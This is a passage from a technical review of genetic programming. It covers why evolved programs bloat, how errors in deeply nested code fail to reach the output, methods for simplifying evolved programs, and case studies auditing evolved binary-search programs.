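The same run can be used to compare two of the theories of growth. Langdon examined 6,695 children that scored worse than their parents. Just over half were smaller than the parent that had supplied the root, and 30% were larger, so damaging crossovers did tend to remove more code than they added, as removal bias implies. But the parents' size showed a much larger effect, as 90% of those that supplied the root were smaller than average. That fits the protection theory better, because small trees have less padding to protect them.

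Protection also implies a rough limit to growth. If a tree has 497 effective nodes, the average in the first run, then 500 crossovers per generation will hit effective code about once when trees have 500 × 497 = 248,500 nodes. Once trees are larger than this, most generations contain no failures for selection to discard, so average size drifts up and down. For a population of 50, Langdon expected a limit of about 25,000 nodes. The median of the average sizes in the ten long runs was 42,507, which is the same order of magnitude, but individual trees grew far beyond the expected limit.

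### Frozen roots

Soule and Heckendorn reported that nodes near the root freeze early. This is likely because almost every crossover in a large tree lands far from the root, and the few that land near it are usually harmful.

Suppose an early multiplexer program happens to have NOR at its root and gets 48 of the 64 cases right. NOR outputs 1 only if both inputs are 0, so it gives the opposite of OR. Replacing it with OR would reverse every output and cut the score to 16. Selection therefore keeps the NOR, and all later improvements have to make both branches return 0 whenever the right answer is 1. The finished program can be correct, but a reader has to work through a double negative left over from the early program.

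Each later addition also becomes fixed once other code depends on it. A programmer who noticed the awkward root could rewrite the whole program, even if it stopped working partway through. GP can make only one change at a time, and the intermediate versions must score well enough to reproduce.

In one of Langdon's multiplexer runs, the effective code looked much the same in generation 4,000 as it had in generation 500. The trees in generation 4,000 had between 843 and 328,723 nodes, but all the effective code in the population occupied only 721 positions around the root, and nearly every tree had the same 82 effective nodes. Other runs on the same task produced different effective code, as expected if early accidents determine its form. Langdon made these observations after the problem was solved, when changing the core could no longer improve fitness, so the evidence that the core freezes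 early comes from Soule and Heckendorn's work.

### How an error dies out

Crossover in deep code can be harmless even if that code runs and feeds into the output. The reason is failed disruption propagation, the dying out of an error inside nested code before it reaches the output. Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*, give a small example. A method should add 2 to its input but a bug makes it multiply by 3. If the result is positive, the next line replaces it with its remainder after division by 4. With an input of 5:

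1. The faulty line produces 15, where the correct line would produce 7.
2. Both numbers are positive, so both versions go on to the same next line.
3. Both numbers leave a remainder of 3.
4. The method returns 3, and the test passes.

With an input of 4, the faulty version returns 0 and the correct one returns 2, so a test would catch the bug. A later step hides an error if it turns the right and wrong values into the same result. Taking a remainder often does this, as does multiplying by zero. Even addition can do it in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, where 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216.

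Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, measured how often this happens in evolved trees. The task was to reproduce the first 20 Fibonacci numbers using addition, subtraction, multiplication, the constants 0 to 3, the position J in the sequence and a function called SRF. SRF looks up one of the program's own earlier answers, and returns a default value if that answer does not exist yet. Langdon evolved populations of 50,000 for 1,000 generations and took one tree from each of ten runs, giving 487,186 nodes in total. Langdon then replaced the value at every node with a random integer, once for each of the 20 fitness cases, for a total of 9,743,720 errors. Of these errors, 99.7% did not change the program's output.

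Five of the ten trees reproduced all 20 numbers exactly. Multiplying their sizes by the percentages that Langdon reports gives the number of nodes at which a random value changed any of the 20 outputs:

| Nodes in the tree | Nodes where an error reached the output |
|---|---|
| 771 | 58 |
| 23,377 | 32 |
| 35,727 | 26 |
| 51,697 | 29 |
| 53,305 | 17 |

The largest of these trees therefore had fewer sensitive nodes than the smallest. Langdon let the trees grow far longer than most practitioners would, so the 99.7% is not typical of ordinary GP. But even in the 771-node tree, more than 92% of nodes were insensitive.

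The effect of an error fell exponentially with depth. Each level of nesting stopped between 18% and 28% of the errors that reached it, so roughly 4% to 14% would remain after ten levels. Most errors that changed an output began within nine levels of the root, although most of the trees were hundreds of levels deep.

Small errors died out much as large ones did. When Langdon added 1 to a value instead of replacing it, the results were almost the same. Langdon looked at the small errors that stopped at the same node in all 20 cases. A fifth of these were multiplied by zero. The others stopped at SRF, nearly always because it returned its default value both before and after the change. SRF returns this default when the program requests an answer that does not exist, and such a request usually remains invalid after either a large or a small change.

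This effect also appears in programs that did not evolve. In *Deep Genetic Programming Trees are Robust*, Langdon (2022) made small changes to random polynomials of 12,500 and 750,000 additions and multiplications. Even with 1,501 test cases, changes deep in the tree seldom affected the score. An error could grow numerically as it moved up the tree, but the number of test cases it affected only fell.

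### Code that people wrote

Programs that people write also tolerate random damage, though less of it. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues copied, deleted or swapped pieces of code in 22 programs, including the compression tool bzip2. They changed only code that the tests ran. On average, 36.8% of the altered programs still passed all their tests.

Weak tests account for some of this. The average was 43.7% for production software, whose tests on average ran less than 40% of the code, but it was still 26.7% for four small sorting programs whose tests ran every instruction. Schulte and colleagues also checked 35 surviving variants of a bubble sort by hand, and all of them still sorted correctly. Among these variants, twelve differed only in the spaces they printed, ten changed internal details without affecting the result, and six did extra work.

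In another experiment, they started from a hand-written insertion sort, made random changes to its assembly code and kept only variants that passed the tests. Over 250 rounds, the programs grew longer and further random changes became less likely to break them. No variant could score better than the original and there was no crossover, so random changes and the requirement to pass the tests were enough to make tidy human code resemble the output of GP. *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) repeated the main experiment in Java and also concluded that this robustness is inherent in software.

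In *Correctness Attraction*, Danglot, Preux and colleagues (2016) provide a closer comparison with the Fibonacci trees. They changed single integer or Boolean values in ten running Java programs of 42 to 568 lines, each with a test that fully determined whether its output was correct. Of 2,917,701 runs with a changed value, 67.76% still gave a correct output, compared with 99.7% for the evolved trees. Nesting depth is a plausible reason for the gap, but the programs differ in too many other ways to be sure.

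Random damage may not behave like real bugs. Jahangirova and colleagues studied 386 bugs from six Java projects, aiming for about 1,000 different executions of each. When they tested single methods, they found practically no cases in which an error arose and then vanished before the method finished. The rate for artificial bugs was 3.7%. When they ran a whole system, a tool that shortens JavaScript code, on 3,779 files, the rate for its 132 real bugs was 11.4%. These figures may be too low for bugs in general, because the real bugs in the study were all ones that somebody had noticed and fixed.

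*Deep Mutations have Little Impact* (Langdon, 2024) found a similar overall rate of about 10% for random changes to an image-processing program written in C. Changes more than 30 nested functions deep almost never affected the output, even when they affected the program's internal data or control flow. Langdon concluded that automatic methods that rely on testing will struggle with deeply nested code. Depth therefore seems to matter more than who or what wrote the program.

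### What tests at the output miss

In Langdon's largest exact Fibonacci tree, only 17 of the 53,305 nodes could change any of the 20 test outputs when disturbed one at a time. An auditor who wants to know how the program produced those outputs can therefore start with these 17 nodes. But a mistake at any of the other 53,288 could go unnoticed in all 20 tests. Langdon calls this effect, failed disruption propagation, a "two edged sword" because it makes software robust but also hides bugs that may later affect a customer.

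Testing a program's output more may not help much if few inputs expose an error. Danglot and colleagues studied a short loop that shifts and combines bits. They ran it on inputs from 0 to 100 and added 1 to the loop counter at every possible step, making 4,950 disturbed runs. Only five gave a wrong answer, for the inputs 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63, each of which is one less than a power of two. An auditor who understands the loop might think of testing those inputs, but a random sample could easily miss them.

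Testers of ordinary software can find hidden errors by looking inside the program instead. Jahangirova and colleagues recommend checking intermediate steps when testing a whole system. *Ripples of a Mutation* reports that tests could have caught many of the artificial bugs they missed by checking the program's internal state. To do this, a tester must know what the intermediate value should be. A programmer can usually say what a method should return, but nobody can say what node 40,000 of an evolved tree should return without first working out what that part of the tree does, which an auditor of evolved code does not know.

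Local introns, which affect the output only on inputs outside the fitness cases, are a further problem. Suppose one of the exact Fibonacci programs also added `SRF 19 0` to its answer. This term returns answer number 19, or 0 if that answer doesn't exist yet. The tests run from J = 0 to J = 19, so answer 19 is never available when the program looks it up. The extra term is therefore always 0, and all 20 tests pass. The tests would reveal an error injected into the default value, but the lookup itself would look like dead code. At J = 20 the lookup succeeds and returns 6,765, so the program outputs 17,711 instead of 10,946.

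The multiplexer experiment avoids this problem because its 64 fitness cases cover every possible input. A subtree that is constant on them is constant everywhere, and an auditor could safely replace it with its value. Few practical programs can be tested on every input, since even two 32-bit inputs have about 18 billion billion combinations. Langdon's multiplexer and Fibonacci programs also have no side effects, so the findings may not carry over to evolved code that changes memory or controls a device.

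Shallower programs would reduce the problem of buried errors. Langdon suggests that the effect of most individual changes cannot be seen when nesting goes deeper than five to seven levels, and recommends structures that keep most of the code close to an output. In linear GP, *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* finds by analysis and experiment that the search can also do better if it keeps programs as small as the task allows and changes several instructions at a time.

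## Measured attempts to make evolved programs smaller

Researchers make evolved programs smaller by restricting growth during the run or by cutting down the finished program, and both approaches usually reduce the number of nodes. An auditor also needs to know whether the smaller program still behaves like the one that evolved, and on which inputs.

### Limits during the run

The oldest limit is a cap on depth, under which the system discards any new tree with more levels than the user allows. Javed, Gobet and Lane (2022), in *Simplification of genetic programs*, call it the easiest and most widely used way to control bloat, but note that users have to guess where to set it and that it may exclude good solutions. Trees within the cap can still be large. With two-argument operations, a tree with 17 levels below its root can have 262,143 nodes.

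Silva (2008), in *Controlling Bloat*, adjusted the cap on program size according to the best solution found so far. On four standard test problems, the adjustable cap controlled bloat more efficiently than a limit on the total number of nodes in the population. It also matched some of the best methods of the time without requiring the user to choose new settings.

Parsimony pressure lowers a program's score in proportion to its size, and Price's theorem can be used to calculate the penalty that keeps the average size steady. Favouring smaller programs can keep a search from reaching the best solution, as Nordin and Banzhaf's polynomial runs and Kötzing and colleagues' work on MAJORITY showed.

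In the Tarpeian method, which Poli and colleagues describe in their field guide, the system randomly picks some of the larger-than-average programs in each generation and gives them the worst possible score without running them. If 400 of 1,000 programs are larger than average and the user sets the rate at 30%, about 120 lose their chance to reproduce. This saves the time needed to run them, but it may discard the best program in the population.

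Operator equalisation controls the distribution of program sizes in the population. It sorts programs into bins by size and limits how many each bin can hold, so a new program can normally enter the population only if its bin has room. Early versions fixed these limits in advance, while later ones adjust them during the run. Operator equalisation can keep GP essentially free of bloat, but the system has to create programs that it then discards.

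Minimalist GP does not use evolution. It builds expressions with MERGE, an operation that *Minimalist Genetic Programming* borrows from linguistics. The system starts with a collection of variables and operators and joins them two at a time. Joining `x` and `+` gives the incomplete piece `x +`, and joining that to `y` gives `x + y`, which the system can run and score. A merge normally uses up both pieces, which limits how large an expression can become. The system repeats the process many times, reuses pieces it has built before and simplifies the result.

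Minimalist GP recovered the exact formula in 264 of 270 runs, with 30 runs on each of nine test formulas. One of the six failures was a product of more than a dozen trigonometric functions, so the method can still produce expressions that are very hard to read. Three other formulas needed operators that the system did not have, and on two of them its error on the training data was about ten times that of an ordinary polynomial. The system also deliberately avoids some formulas, for example by shortening `cos(sin(x))` to `cos(x)`, because people find such nested functions hard to interpret. It has no numerical constants yet, and the paper compares it only with polynomial fits, so any loss in search performance relative to standard GP is unknown.

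Of these methods, only Minimalist GP edits programs, and only in its final step. A program under a 100-node cap may still contain 60 nodes of introns, and removing them requires simplifying the program.

### Deleting instructions that cannot matter

Exact simplification produces a smaller program that gives the same output on every possible input. Data-relative simplification guarantees the same or nearly the same output only on a given set of inputs, usually the fitness cases.

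The easiest exact method removes structural introns from linear programs. Consider this version of the program for x² + x + 1, which returns its answer in R0:

1. `R1 = x + 1`
2. `R2 = x * x`
3. `R1 = R1 * x`
4. `R2 = R2 + R1`
5. `R0 = R1 + 1`

The simplifier works from the last instruction to the first and keeps a list of the registers whose values still matter. At the start the list contains only R0. The simplifier keeps instruction 5 because it writes to R0, then replaces R0 with R1 on the list because instruction 5 reads R1. It deletes instructions 4 and 2 because they write to R2, which is not on the list, and keeps instructions 3 and 1 because they write to R1.

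The method takes a single pass and needs no test data. In a program without loops, branches or side effects, the three remaining instructions give the same output as the original five on every input. However, the method would keep a semantic intron such as `R1 = R1 + 0`, because that instruction writes to a register that affects the output.

Trees need other methods because every branch feeds into the node above it. One method in the survey by Javed and colleagues marks each node that runs while the system scores a program, then deletes the nodes that never ran. Javed and colleagues class this method as exact, but the deleted nodes may be local introns, such as a branch that runs only when two inputs are both true, a combination that no fitness case contains.

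### Rewriting by rules

Algebraic rewriting replaces a pattern in the code with a shorter equivalent. For example, Javed and colleagues describe an `if` statement that returns `b` whether or not its condition holds, which a rule can replace with `b`. Someone who knows the subject has to write the rules, and the result can depend on the order in which the system applies them.

Take the expression `(x * (y + 1) - x * y) + 0 * z`, which has 13 nodes. A rewriter that accepts only shorter forms proceeds as follows:

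1. Zero times anything is zero, so `0 * z` becomes `0`. This leaves 11 nodes.
2. Adding zero changes nothing, so the `+ 0` disappears. This leaves `x * (y + 1) - x * y`, with 9 nodes.
3. No common rule shortens what remains, so the rewriter stops.

Multiplying out the bracket shows that the expression equals x. But the first step gives `(x * y + x * 1) - x * y`, which has 11 nodes, and the rewriter rejects it because it is longer. A rewriter that always multiplied out would solve this example but lengthen others. It would turn `(x + 1) * (y + 1)`, with 7 nodes, into `x * y + x + y + 1`, with 9.

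The rules must also match the operators the program uses. In ordinary algebra, x × y divided by y is x. With GP's protected division, `(x * y) % y` returns 1 when y is 0, whatever x is, so a rewriter that replaces it with `x` can change the program's output at y = 0.

### Storing every form at once

Equality saturation keeps every form of an expression it finds and picks the smallest at the end, so it doesn't have to choose between shorter and longer forms along the way. *Target-Aware Implementation of Real Expressions* (2024) describes the data structure it uses, called an e-graph, which groups equal expressions together. Applying a rewrite rule adds a new form to a group but never removes the old one, so the system can explore many orders of applying the rules at the same time.

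For `x * (y + 1) - x * y`, the e-graph starts with one group for the whole expression and one for each of its parts, including `x * (y + 1)`, `x * y` and `x`. Three rules are then enough:

1. Multiplying out shows that `x * (y + 1)` equals `x * y + x * 1`. The system adds the new form to the group for `x * (y + 1)` and keeps the old form.
2. Multiplying by one changes nothing, so the system merges the group for `x * 1` with the group for `x`. The group for `x * (y + 1)` now also contains `x * y + x`.
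3. Subtracting a term from a sum that contains it leaves the rest of the sum, so `(x * y + x) - x * y` equals `x`. The system merges the group for the whole expression with the group for `x`.

The group for the whole expression now contains both the original 9-node form and plain `x`. The system extracts the smallest member, `x`. If every rule preserves equality, the extracted expression equals the original.

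This equality holds for real numbers, which computers only approximate. At x = 1 and y = 16,777,216, 32-bit arithmetic loses the added 1 to rounding, so the 9-node form returns 0, while the simplified form returns 1. The tool Herbie uses such differences, applying equality saturation with 325 hand-written rules to find forms of a formula with less rounding error. An auditor who wants strict equality has to check the rules against the arithmetic of the machine that will run the program.

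Equality saturation can also run out of time or memory, because the number of stored forms may grow very quickly. It can miss equivalences that its rules do not cover. No set of rules can cover them all, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent.

### Surplus constants in evolved equations

Researchers have recently applied equality saturation to symbolic regression, the fitting of equations to data by searching through possible formulas. Evolved equations often contain more adjustable constants than they need. For example, `a * (b * x) + c + d` has four constants, but they affect the output only through the product ab and the sum c + d. If the best fit is 6x + 5, then a = 2 and b = 3 work as well as a = 60 and b = 0.1, so a reader who interprets b on its own will be misled.

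*Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports that earlier tests found surplus constants, to varying degrees, in the equations produced by every popular symbolic regression program tested. Simplifying the equations with equality saturation removed almost all of the surplus, while SymPy, a widely used algebra library, sometimes increased the number of constants. Follow-up work found that surplus constants can also hinder the search, because they make the best values for the constants harder to find.

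*Improving Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression with Equality Graphs* (2025) presents eggp, a system that uses an equality graph (e-graph) during the run. Its crossover and mutation are designed to produce expressions that are not equivalent to any the search has already visited. But eggp still selects parents by score, and *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* reports that eggp can settle too early on one kind of solution. That paper's system, SymRegg, keeps the e-graph but drops selection of parents by score.

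Researchers disagree about whether redundancy always harms a search. It may help, some argue, because several equivalent forms of an expression give evolution several routes to a good solution. Javed and colleagues also warn that simplifying during a run can reduce the variety of programs and trap the search. To avoid this, some researchers simplify only every few generations or only part of the population. Simplifying once, after the run, avoids the problem and is enough for an audit.

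### Replacing code by its results

Numerical simplification measures what each part of a program contributes on the training data, so it can remove code that affects the output only slightly, which rewriting rules cannot do. One system that Javed and colleagues describe deletes a branch if its effect on the node above it stays below a threshold, and replaces a branch with a constant if the branch's output hardly varies. They give the example of c = a + b with a = 300,000,000 and b = 0.000001, where b seems too small to matter.

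Whether b matters depends on what the program does next. If it then computes `(c - a) * 1000000`, the result is about 1 with b and 0 without it. A safer test compares the whole program's output before and after the cut. Some systems do this, but only on the data they have.

The term "exact" hides this limitation. Javed and colleagues define exact simplification as preserving what a program computes, but also count numerical simplification as exact once the user has chosen a suitable threshold. An auditor who reads that a program was simplified "exactly" should ask whether its behavior is preserved on every input or only on the training data.

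Banzhaf and Bakurov use a numerical method to extract the phenotype, or effective code, from evolved trees. It relies on outputs that the system has to calculate anyway when it scores a program:

1. Run the program on every row of the training data and record the outputs of every subtree, including single inputs and constants.
2. Measure the distance between the outputs of each pair of subtrees.
3. List the pairs whose distance is small enough for them to count as equivalent.
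4. Take the largest subtree on the list and replace it with the smallest one equivalent to it.
5. Remove the replaced subtree and everything inside it from the list, and repeat until the list is empty.

For an "exact" phenotype, the distance must be zero after rounding to five decimal places. The two subtrees may be in different parts of the program. If one branch contains `3 * x` and another contains `x + x + x`, the method replaces the longer form with the shorter one because their outputs match, without using any rule about multiplication.

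For an "approximate" phenotype, the user sets a percentage t, and the closest t% of all pairs of subtrees count as equivalent. Banzhaf and Bakurov tried 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20%. These percentages do not limit the error in the program's output. A tree with 15 nodes has 105 pairs, so at 10% about ten count as equivalent even if the tree contains no redundant code.

Tests of the method used five real datasets, with 30 runs of 100 generations each and no depth limit. Exact phenotypes were on average 2 to 3 times smaller than the evolved trees, and approximate ones 10 to 20 times smaller. The exact phenotypes also grew during the runs, though much more slowly than the full trees.

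Approximation lowered the population's average error on both training and new data. One plausible reason is that many programs in a population are bad, and cutting them down to a few nodes makes their outputs less extreme. But a user normally deploys the best program, and the best programs got worse. With rough approximation, they showed virtually no improvement over the whole run, which suggests that approximation removed the code responsible for their better scores.

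Banzhaf and Bakurov illustrate this with the best program from one run on data about how much fresh concrete slumps. The exact phenotype left out a subtree that the program multiplied by zero, and the 2.5% setting gave the same result. At the rougher settings, the program shrank to a single node, which they describe as of little use.

The large reductions in size therefore came from changing what the programs compute. The smaller reductions, by a factor of 2 or 3, preserved the outputs on the training rows, apart from rounding errors in about 1% of cases. Banzhaf and Bakurov call these phenotypes exact, but their method checks only the training rows, so it doesn't establish that the outputs are preserved on other inputs.

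### Learning shortcuts from a dataset

*Inexact Simplification of Symbolic Regression Expressions with Locality-sensitive Hashing* (Aldeia, de França and La Cava, 2024) describes a system that keeps a table of subtrees from across the entire run, indexed by their outputs on the training data. When a new subtree produces outputs similar to those of a stored one, the system replaces the new subtree with the smallest subtree in the same table entry.

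To find similar outputs quickly, the system gives each subtree a 256-bit code. It treats the subtree's outputs as a vector, takes the dot product with each of 256 random vectors, and records whether each result is positive. If the angle between two output vectors is θ, their codes agree on any given bit with probability 1 − θ/180°. All 256 bits match about 87% of the time at an angle of 0.1°, but only about 24% of the time at 1°.

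The code depends on a vector's direction but not its length, so x and 2x share a code. The system therefore also checks that the closest stored outputs lie within a set distance. However, it uses the smallest subtree in the entry as the replacement, even if another is closer.

In a run on yacht-resistance data, the system found some simplifications that hold for any input. It replaced `x5 * x5` with the square of x5, and it dropped the absolute value around a square. But it also replaced the larger of x5² and x0 with x5², because x5² was always larger in the data. For a yacht with x5 = 0.3 and x0 = 0.5, the original would return 0.5 and the replacement 0.09. It likewise replaced the smaller of x2 and x6 with x2. Aldeia and colleagues present the system's ability to learn such facts about a dataset as an advantage, but they acknowledge that some substitutions are "exact only on the training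 data".

One study compared runs with and without simplification on six datasets, 30 times each. The final equations were no smaller with simplification. It freed up space during the run, and evolution probably filled that space with more useful code. The equations from runs with simplification contained fewer and less deeply nested nonlinear functions, and their error on new data was typically about 20% lower than in the matching runs without it. Most runs with simplification took longer because the system had to adjust the constants again after simplifying.

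Aldeia (2025) later built the method into a larger system, described in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*. On a large benchmark, no competing method beat that system on both accuracy and simplicity. The system also included new ways to select parents and adjust constants, so this result does not show how much the simplification contributed.

### Deleting at random and testing again

Push programs tolerate deletion well, because any sequence of Push instructions is a valid program. Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, used this to simplify evolved solutions to 24 programming exercises from introductory courses. Their basic method removes one or two random pieces of code, or sometimes a pair of brackets, and reruns the program on all the training cases. It keeps the change if the error on every case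 is the same as before, and otherwise restores the previous version. It repeats this 10,000 times.

The other four methods switch off instructions instead of deleting them. Some can switch an instruction back on later, which helps when a bad early choice blocks further progress. Some can also replace an instruction with one that does nothing but still takes up a place in the program. The placeholder matters because Push programs can use the number of instructions waiting to run as a numerical constant, so deleting an instruction that never runs can change a number elsewhere in the program.

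Helmuth and colleagues started with about 900 programs that passed all their training cases and simplified each one 100 times with each method. Most programs shrank to half their size or less, and the differences between the methods were small. The researchers then ran the simplified programs on test cases that neither evolution nor the simplifier had used. They count a program as generalising if it passes all of these unseen tests:

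| | Generalised after simplification | Did not generalise after simplification |
|---|---|---|
| Original program generalised | 289,265 | 3,735 |
| Original program did not generalise | 53,787 | 102,617 |

Simplification raised the share of programs that generalised from 65% to 76%. It repaired about a third of the programs that had failed the unseen tests and broke about 1.3% of those that had passed. Programs whose final size was below about 25 were the most likely to be repaired. Helmuth and colleagues suspect that large programs contain ad hoc parts that fit individual training cases, and recommend that users of PushGP always simplify the final program.

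An exact method could not have produced these results because, as Helmuth and colleagues point out, simplification that preserves a program's output on every input cannot improve its performance on unseen data. In their experiment, simplification changed whether a program passed the unseen tests in 57,522 of 449,404 cases, or about 13%. The share of programs whose behaviour changed is probably higher, because this figure does not count a program that failed ten unseen tests before simplification and a different ten afterwards.

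The outcome can vary even when the same method simplifies the same program. One evolved solution to an exercise called Double Letters passed all the unseen tests, but only 37 of its 100 simplifications with the basic method did. All 100 gave the same errors as the original on the training cases, so an auditor could not tell from those cases whether a given simplification was among the 37.

### Which program to deploy

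Suppose evolution produces the program x + 5 × max(0, z − 100), which adds 5 for every unit by which z exceeds 100. Suppose also that z never exceeds 100 in the training data:

| x | z | z − 100 | max(0, z − 100) | Output of the whole program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | −60 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 75 | −25 | 0 | 5 |
| 9 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

On these rows, the whole program gives the same outputs as the single node `x`, so Banzhaf and Bakurov's method would replace all nine nodes with `x`, even at its "exact" setting. But at z = 120 the evolved program returns x + 100. For x = 7, it returns 107, while the simplified program returns 7.

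Testing on fresh data may not reveal the difference. If z exceeds 100 in one of every thousand cases, a random sample of 500 cases has about a 61% chance of containing no such case.

The training data also don't show which answer is right at z = 120. The extra term may be junk that selection never favored removing, or it may have come from an earlier program where it was useful. Helmuth and colleagues' results suggest that the shorter program is often more likely to be right, at least for the kind of exercises they studied. Those results don't put a bound on what this particular program will do.

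Exact rewriting would leave the term in place, because no valid rule removes it. But if the auditor can establish that z will never exceed 100, the term is always zero, and a rewriter given this fact can reduce the program to `x` exactly, for all permitted inputs. The user can enforce the condition by adding a check that rejects any input with z above 100, which also makes explicit an assumption that was hidden in the training data.

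Without such a guarantee, the user must deploy the program that the auditor read. If the auditor reads `x` but the user runs the nine-node original, nobody has examined the running program for z > 100. If the user deploys the simplified program, they have to repeat every test on it, because the earlier tests were run on a different program. If it is too inaccurate, as the roughly approximated programs were, the auditor has to examine the larger program instead.

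When simplification is exact, an auditor can read the short version and the user can deploy either version, as long as the rewriting rules hold in the arithmetic of the machine that runs the program.

After a data-relative simplification, the original evolved program is worth keeping for comparison. The auditor can run both versions on a wide range of inputs, including values outside the training data, and look for disagreements. In this example, the two versions disagree whenever z is above 100. The training data doesn't specify what the output should be at z = 120, but someone who knows the application can.

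## Case studies: evolved programs taken apart

Someone still has to explain the code that remains after the surplus is removed. A few researchers have analyzed individual evolved programs in enough detail to show how hard that is.

### A line that looks like a mistake

Wolfson and colleagues evolved only the body of a loop. A fixed template, written by people, set `M0` to the first position in the array, `M1` to the last and `INDEX` to 0, then ran the loop and returned `INDEX`. For an array of n elements the loop ran log₂ n times, rounded up, which is too few passes to check the elements one by one. The 35 programs that passed every test had between 42 and 244 nodes. On each pass, the binary search that the group had cut to 14 nodes does the following:

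```
INDEX = midpoint of M0 and M1
if KEY is larger than the element at INDEX:
    M0 = midpoint of M0 and M1
    INDEX = M1
otherwise:
    M1 = midpoint of M0 and M1
```

Suppose the array is 10, 20, 30, 40, so that the loop runs twice, and the key is 20:

1. On the first pass, the midpoint of positions 0 and 3 is 1, because the division rounds down. The element there is 20, so the search has already succeeded, but the template has no way to stop early. The key is not larger than the element, so `M1` becomes 1.
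2. On the second pass, the midpoint of positions 0 and 1 is 0, and `INDEX` moves off the right answer. The key is larger than 10, so `M0` becomes 0, which it already was, and `INDEX = M1` moves `INDEX` back to 1.

Without `INDEX = M1`, the program would return position 0 for the key 20 and position 2 for the key 40. The midpoint of two neighbouring positions always rounds down to the lower one, so halving the range never reaches the upper one. Each pass halves the number of positions where the key could be, rounding up, so at most two are left when the last pass begins. If there are two, the midpoint is the first and `M1` is the second.

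The group also evolved programs for an easier version of the task, in which the loop runs n times and the array need not be sorted. One of them, shown here in Java, contains another odd assignment to a variable:

```
if (arr[INDEX] == KEY)
    M1 = (M0+M1)/2;
else
    INDEX = ITER;
```

Here `arr[INDEX]` is the element at position `INDEX`. `ITER` counts the passes, so `INDEX` moves along the array until it reaches the key and then stays there. Both odd assignments look pointless, but only the one to `M1` can be deleted without affecting the answer, because nothing else in the program reads `M1`.

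In the binary search runs, Wolfson's group had supplied the midpoint as a building block. When they removed it and let evolution build its own, 12 of 50 runs produced a perfect program. One of these calculates the midpoint as `((1+M0)+M1)/2`, which rounds up and so does reach the upper of two neighbouring positions. The program therefore doesn't need `INDEX = M1`. An auditor who had worked out the first program would have to start again on this one, even though both perform binary search.

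### Wrong about one key

The seven near-perfect programs, which each failed on a single key, scored 99.96%, the score expected from one miss per array. The test arrays, one of each length from 2 to 5,000, hold 12,502,499 keys in total, so one miss in each makes 4,999 misses, or 0.04%. Such a program is wrong half the time on an array of two elements, but only once in 5,000 searches on the longest array.

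It is easy to write a program that fails in this way. This one is an illustration, not one of the seven, but it uses the same building blocks:

```
if (arr[INDEX] != KEY) {
    if (KEY > arr[INDEX]) M0 = INDEX; else M1 = INDEX;
    INDEX = (M0+M1)/2;
}
```

This program looks tidier than the evolved one, and `INDEX` stops changing once it reaches the key. But the midpoint rounds down and never reaches the last position, so the program misses the last key in every array. A reader who saw both programs might well trust the wrong one. Wolfson and colleagues quote the computer scientist Donald Knuth's observation that many good programmers get binary search wrong the first few times.

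The group trained and tested its programs only on keys that were in the array. For other keys, they suggest a wrapper that checks the returned position and reports "not found" if the key is not at that position. With one of the seven faulty programs, this wrapper would report "not found" for a key that is in the array. Random tests on long arrays would seldom pick that key, but someone who understood the rounding would try it first.

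### Comparing 35 solutions

Wolfson's group also built a system called G-PEA to help people read the larger programs. It borrows an idea from biology: a stretch of genome that many species share probably does something important. If programs from separate runs contain similar code, that code is likely to matter too. The analysis has four steps:

1. Collect the 35 correct programs and tidy them with simple rewriting rules. This left between 17 and 175 nodes in each.
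2. Compare every pair of subtrees and give each pair a distance between 0 (the same effect) and 1 (no sign of similarity).
3. Look for groups of subtrees in which every pair is at a distance of 0.3 or less. Each program can contribute only one subtree to a group, so copies within a program don't count.
4. Have a person examine each group and work out what task its members share.

The distance measures how much editing it takes to turn one subtree into the other. G-PEA compares an `if` statement with other code by averaging the distances from each of its two branches to that code, as though the condition held half the time. It compares two `if` statements with equivalent conditions by averaging the distance between their first branches and the distance between their second branches.

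One of the evolved programs contained this 23-node fragment:

```
if (KEY > arr[INDEX])
    M0 = (M0+M1)/2;
else if (KEY > arr[INDEX]) {
    if (KEY > arr[INDEX]) { }
    else if (KEY > arr[INDEX])
        INDEX = (M0+M1)/2;
}
```

Another contained a seven-node fragment, `if (arr[INDEX] < KEY) M0 = (M0+M1)/2`. The outer conditions are equivalent and the first branches are identical, so any distance must come from the second branches. In the short fragment, the second branch does nothing. In the long one, the innermost `if` has one branch that sets `INDEX` (distance 1 from doing nothing) and one that does nothing (distance 0), for an average of 0.5. The `if` around it halves this to 0.25, and the next one halves it again to 0.125. Averaging that with the zero for the first branches gives 0.0625, which matches G-PEA's result.

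The two fragments do exactly the same thing, because the inner code can run only if a condition that has just failed now holds. G-PEA rates them as similar because each level of nesting halves the difference, without analysing whether the inner code can run.

For the same reason, G-PEA can understate differences that matter. Code beneath four nested `if` statements can add at most a sixteenth to the distance, however important it is. In another pair, with a distance of only 0.024, the fragments behave differently when the element at `INDEX` is the key, which is when the search succeeds. A low distance therefore does not show that two fragments handle special cases the same way, and the seven near-perfect programs failed on special cases.

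Wolfson and colleagues describe three of the groups that G-PEA found, each drawn from six or seven programs. The fragments in one group all lower `M1` when the key is smaller than the element, which is an ordinary part of binary search. Another group included a 41-node fragment that would have been very hard to follow on its own, along with an equivalent 20-node fragment.

The fragments in the remaining group do nothing if the element at `INDEX` is the key, and otherwise move `INDEX` to the midpoint. This puzzled the researchers, who had to look at the complete programs to find out why it was useful. Wherever a fragment ran, `INDEX` already equalled `M1`, so the fragment checks the upper end of the range before moving `INDEX`. This deals with the same rounding problem as before. Two of the fragments were in code that could never run, possibly left over from an ancestor that had used it. Similar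 code in several programs is a good hint that the code matters, but not proof that it matters in any particular program.

G-PEA showed the researchers where to look, but they still had to choose the editing costs and the 0.3 threshold, name the tasks and check which fragments ran. They also had 35 correct solutions to compare and knew the textbook algorithm that those solutions resembled. An auditor has neither advantage when a compute-intensive run has produced only one program and that program uses an unfamiliar method. Wolfson and colleagues, who published the work in 2011, conceded that some might call their problem simple and planned to try harder ones.

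### Instructions with several jobs

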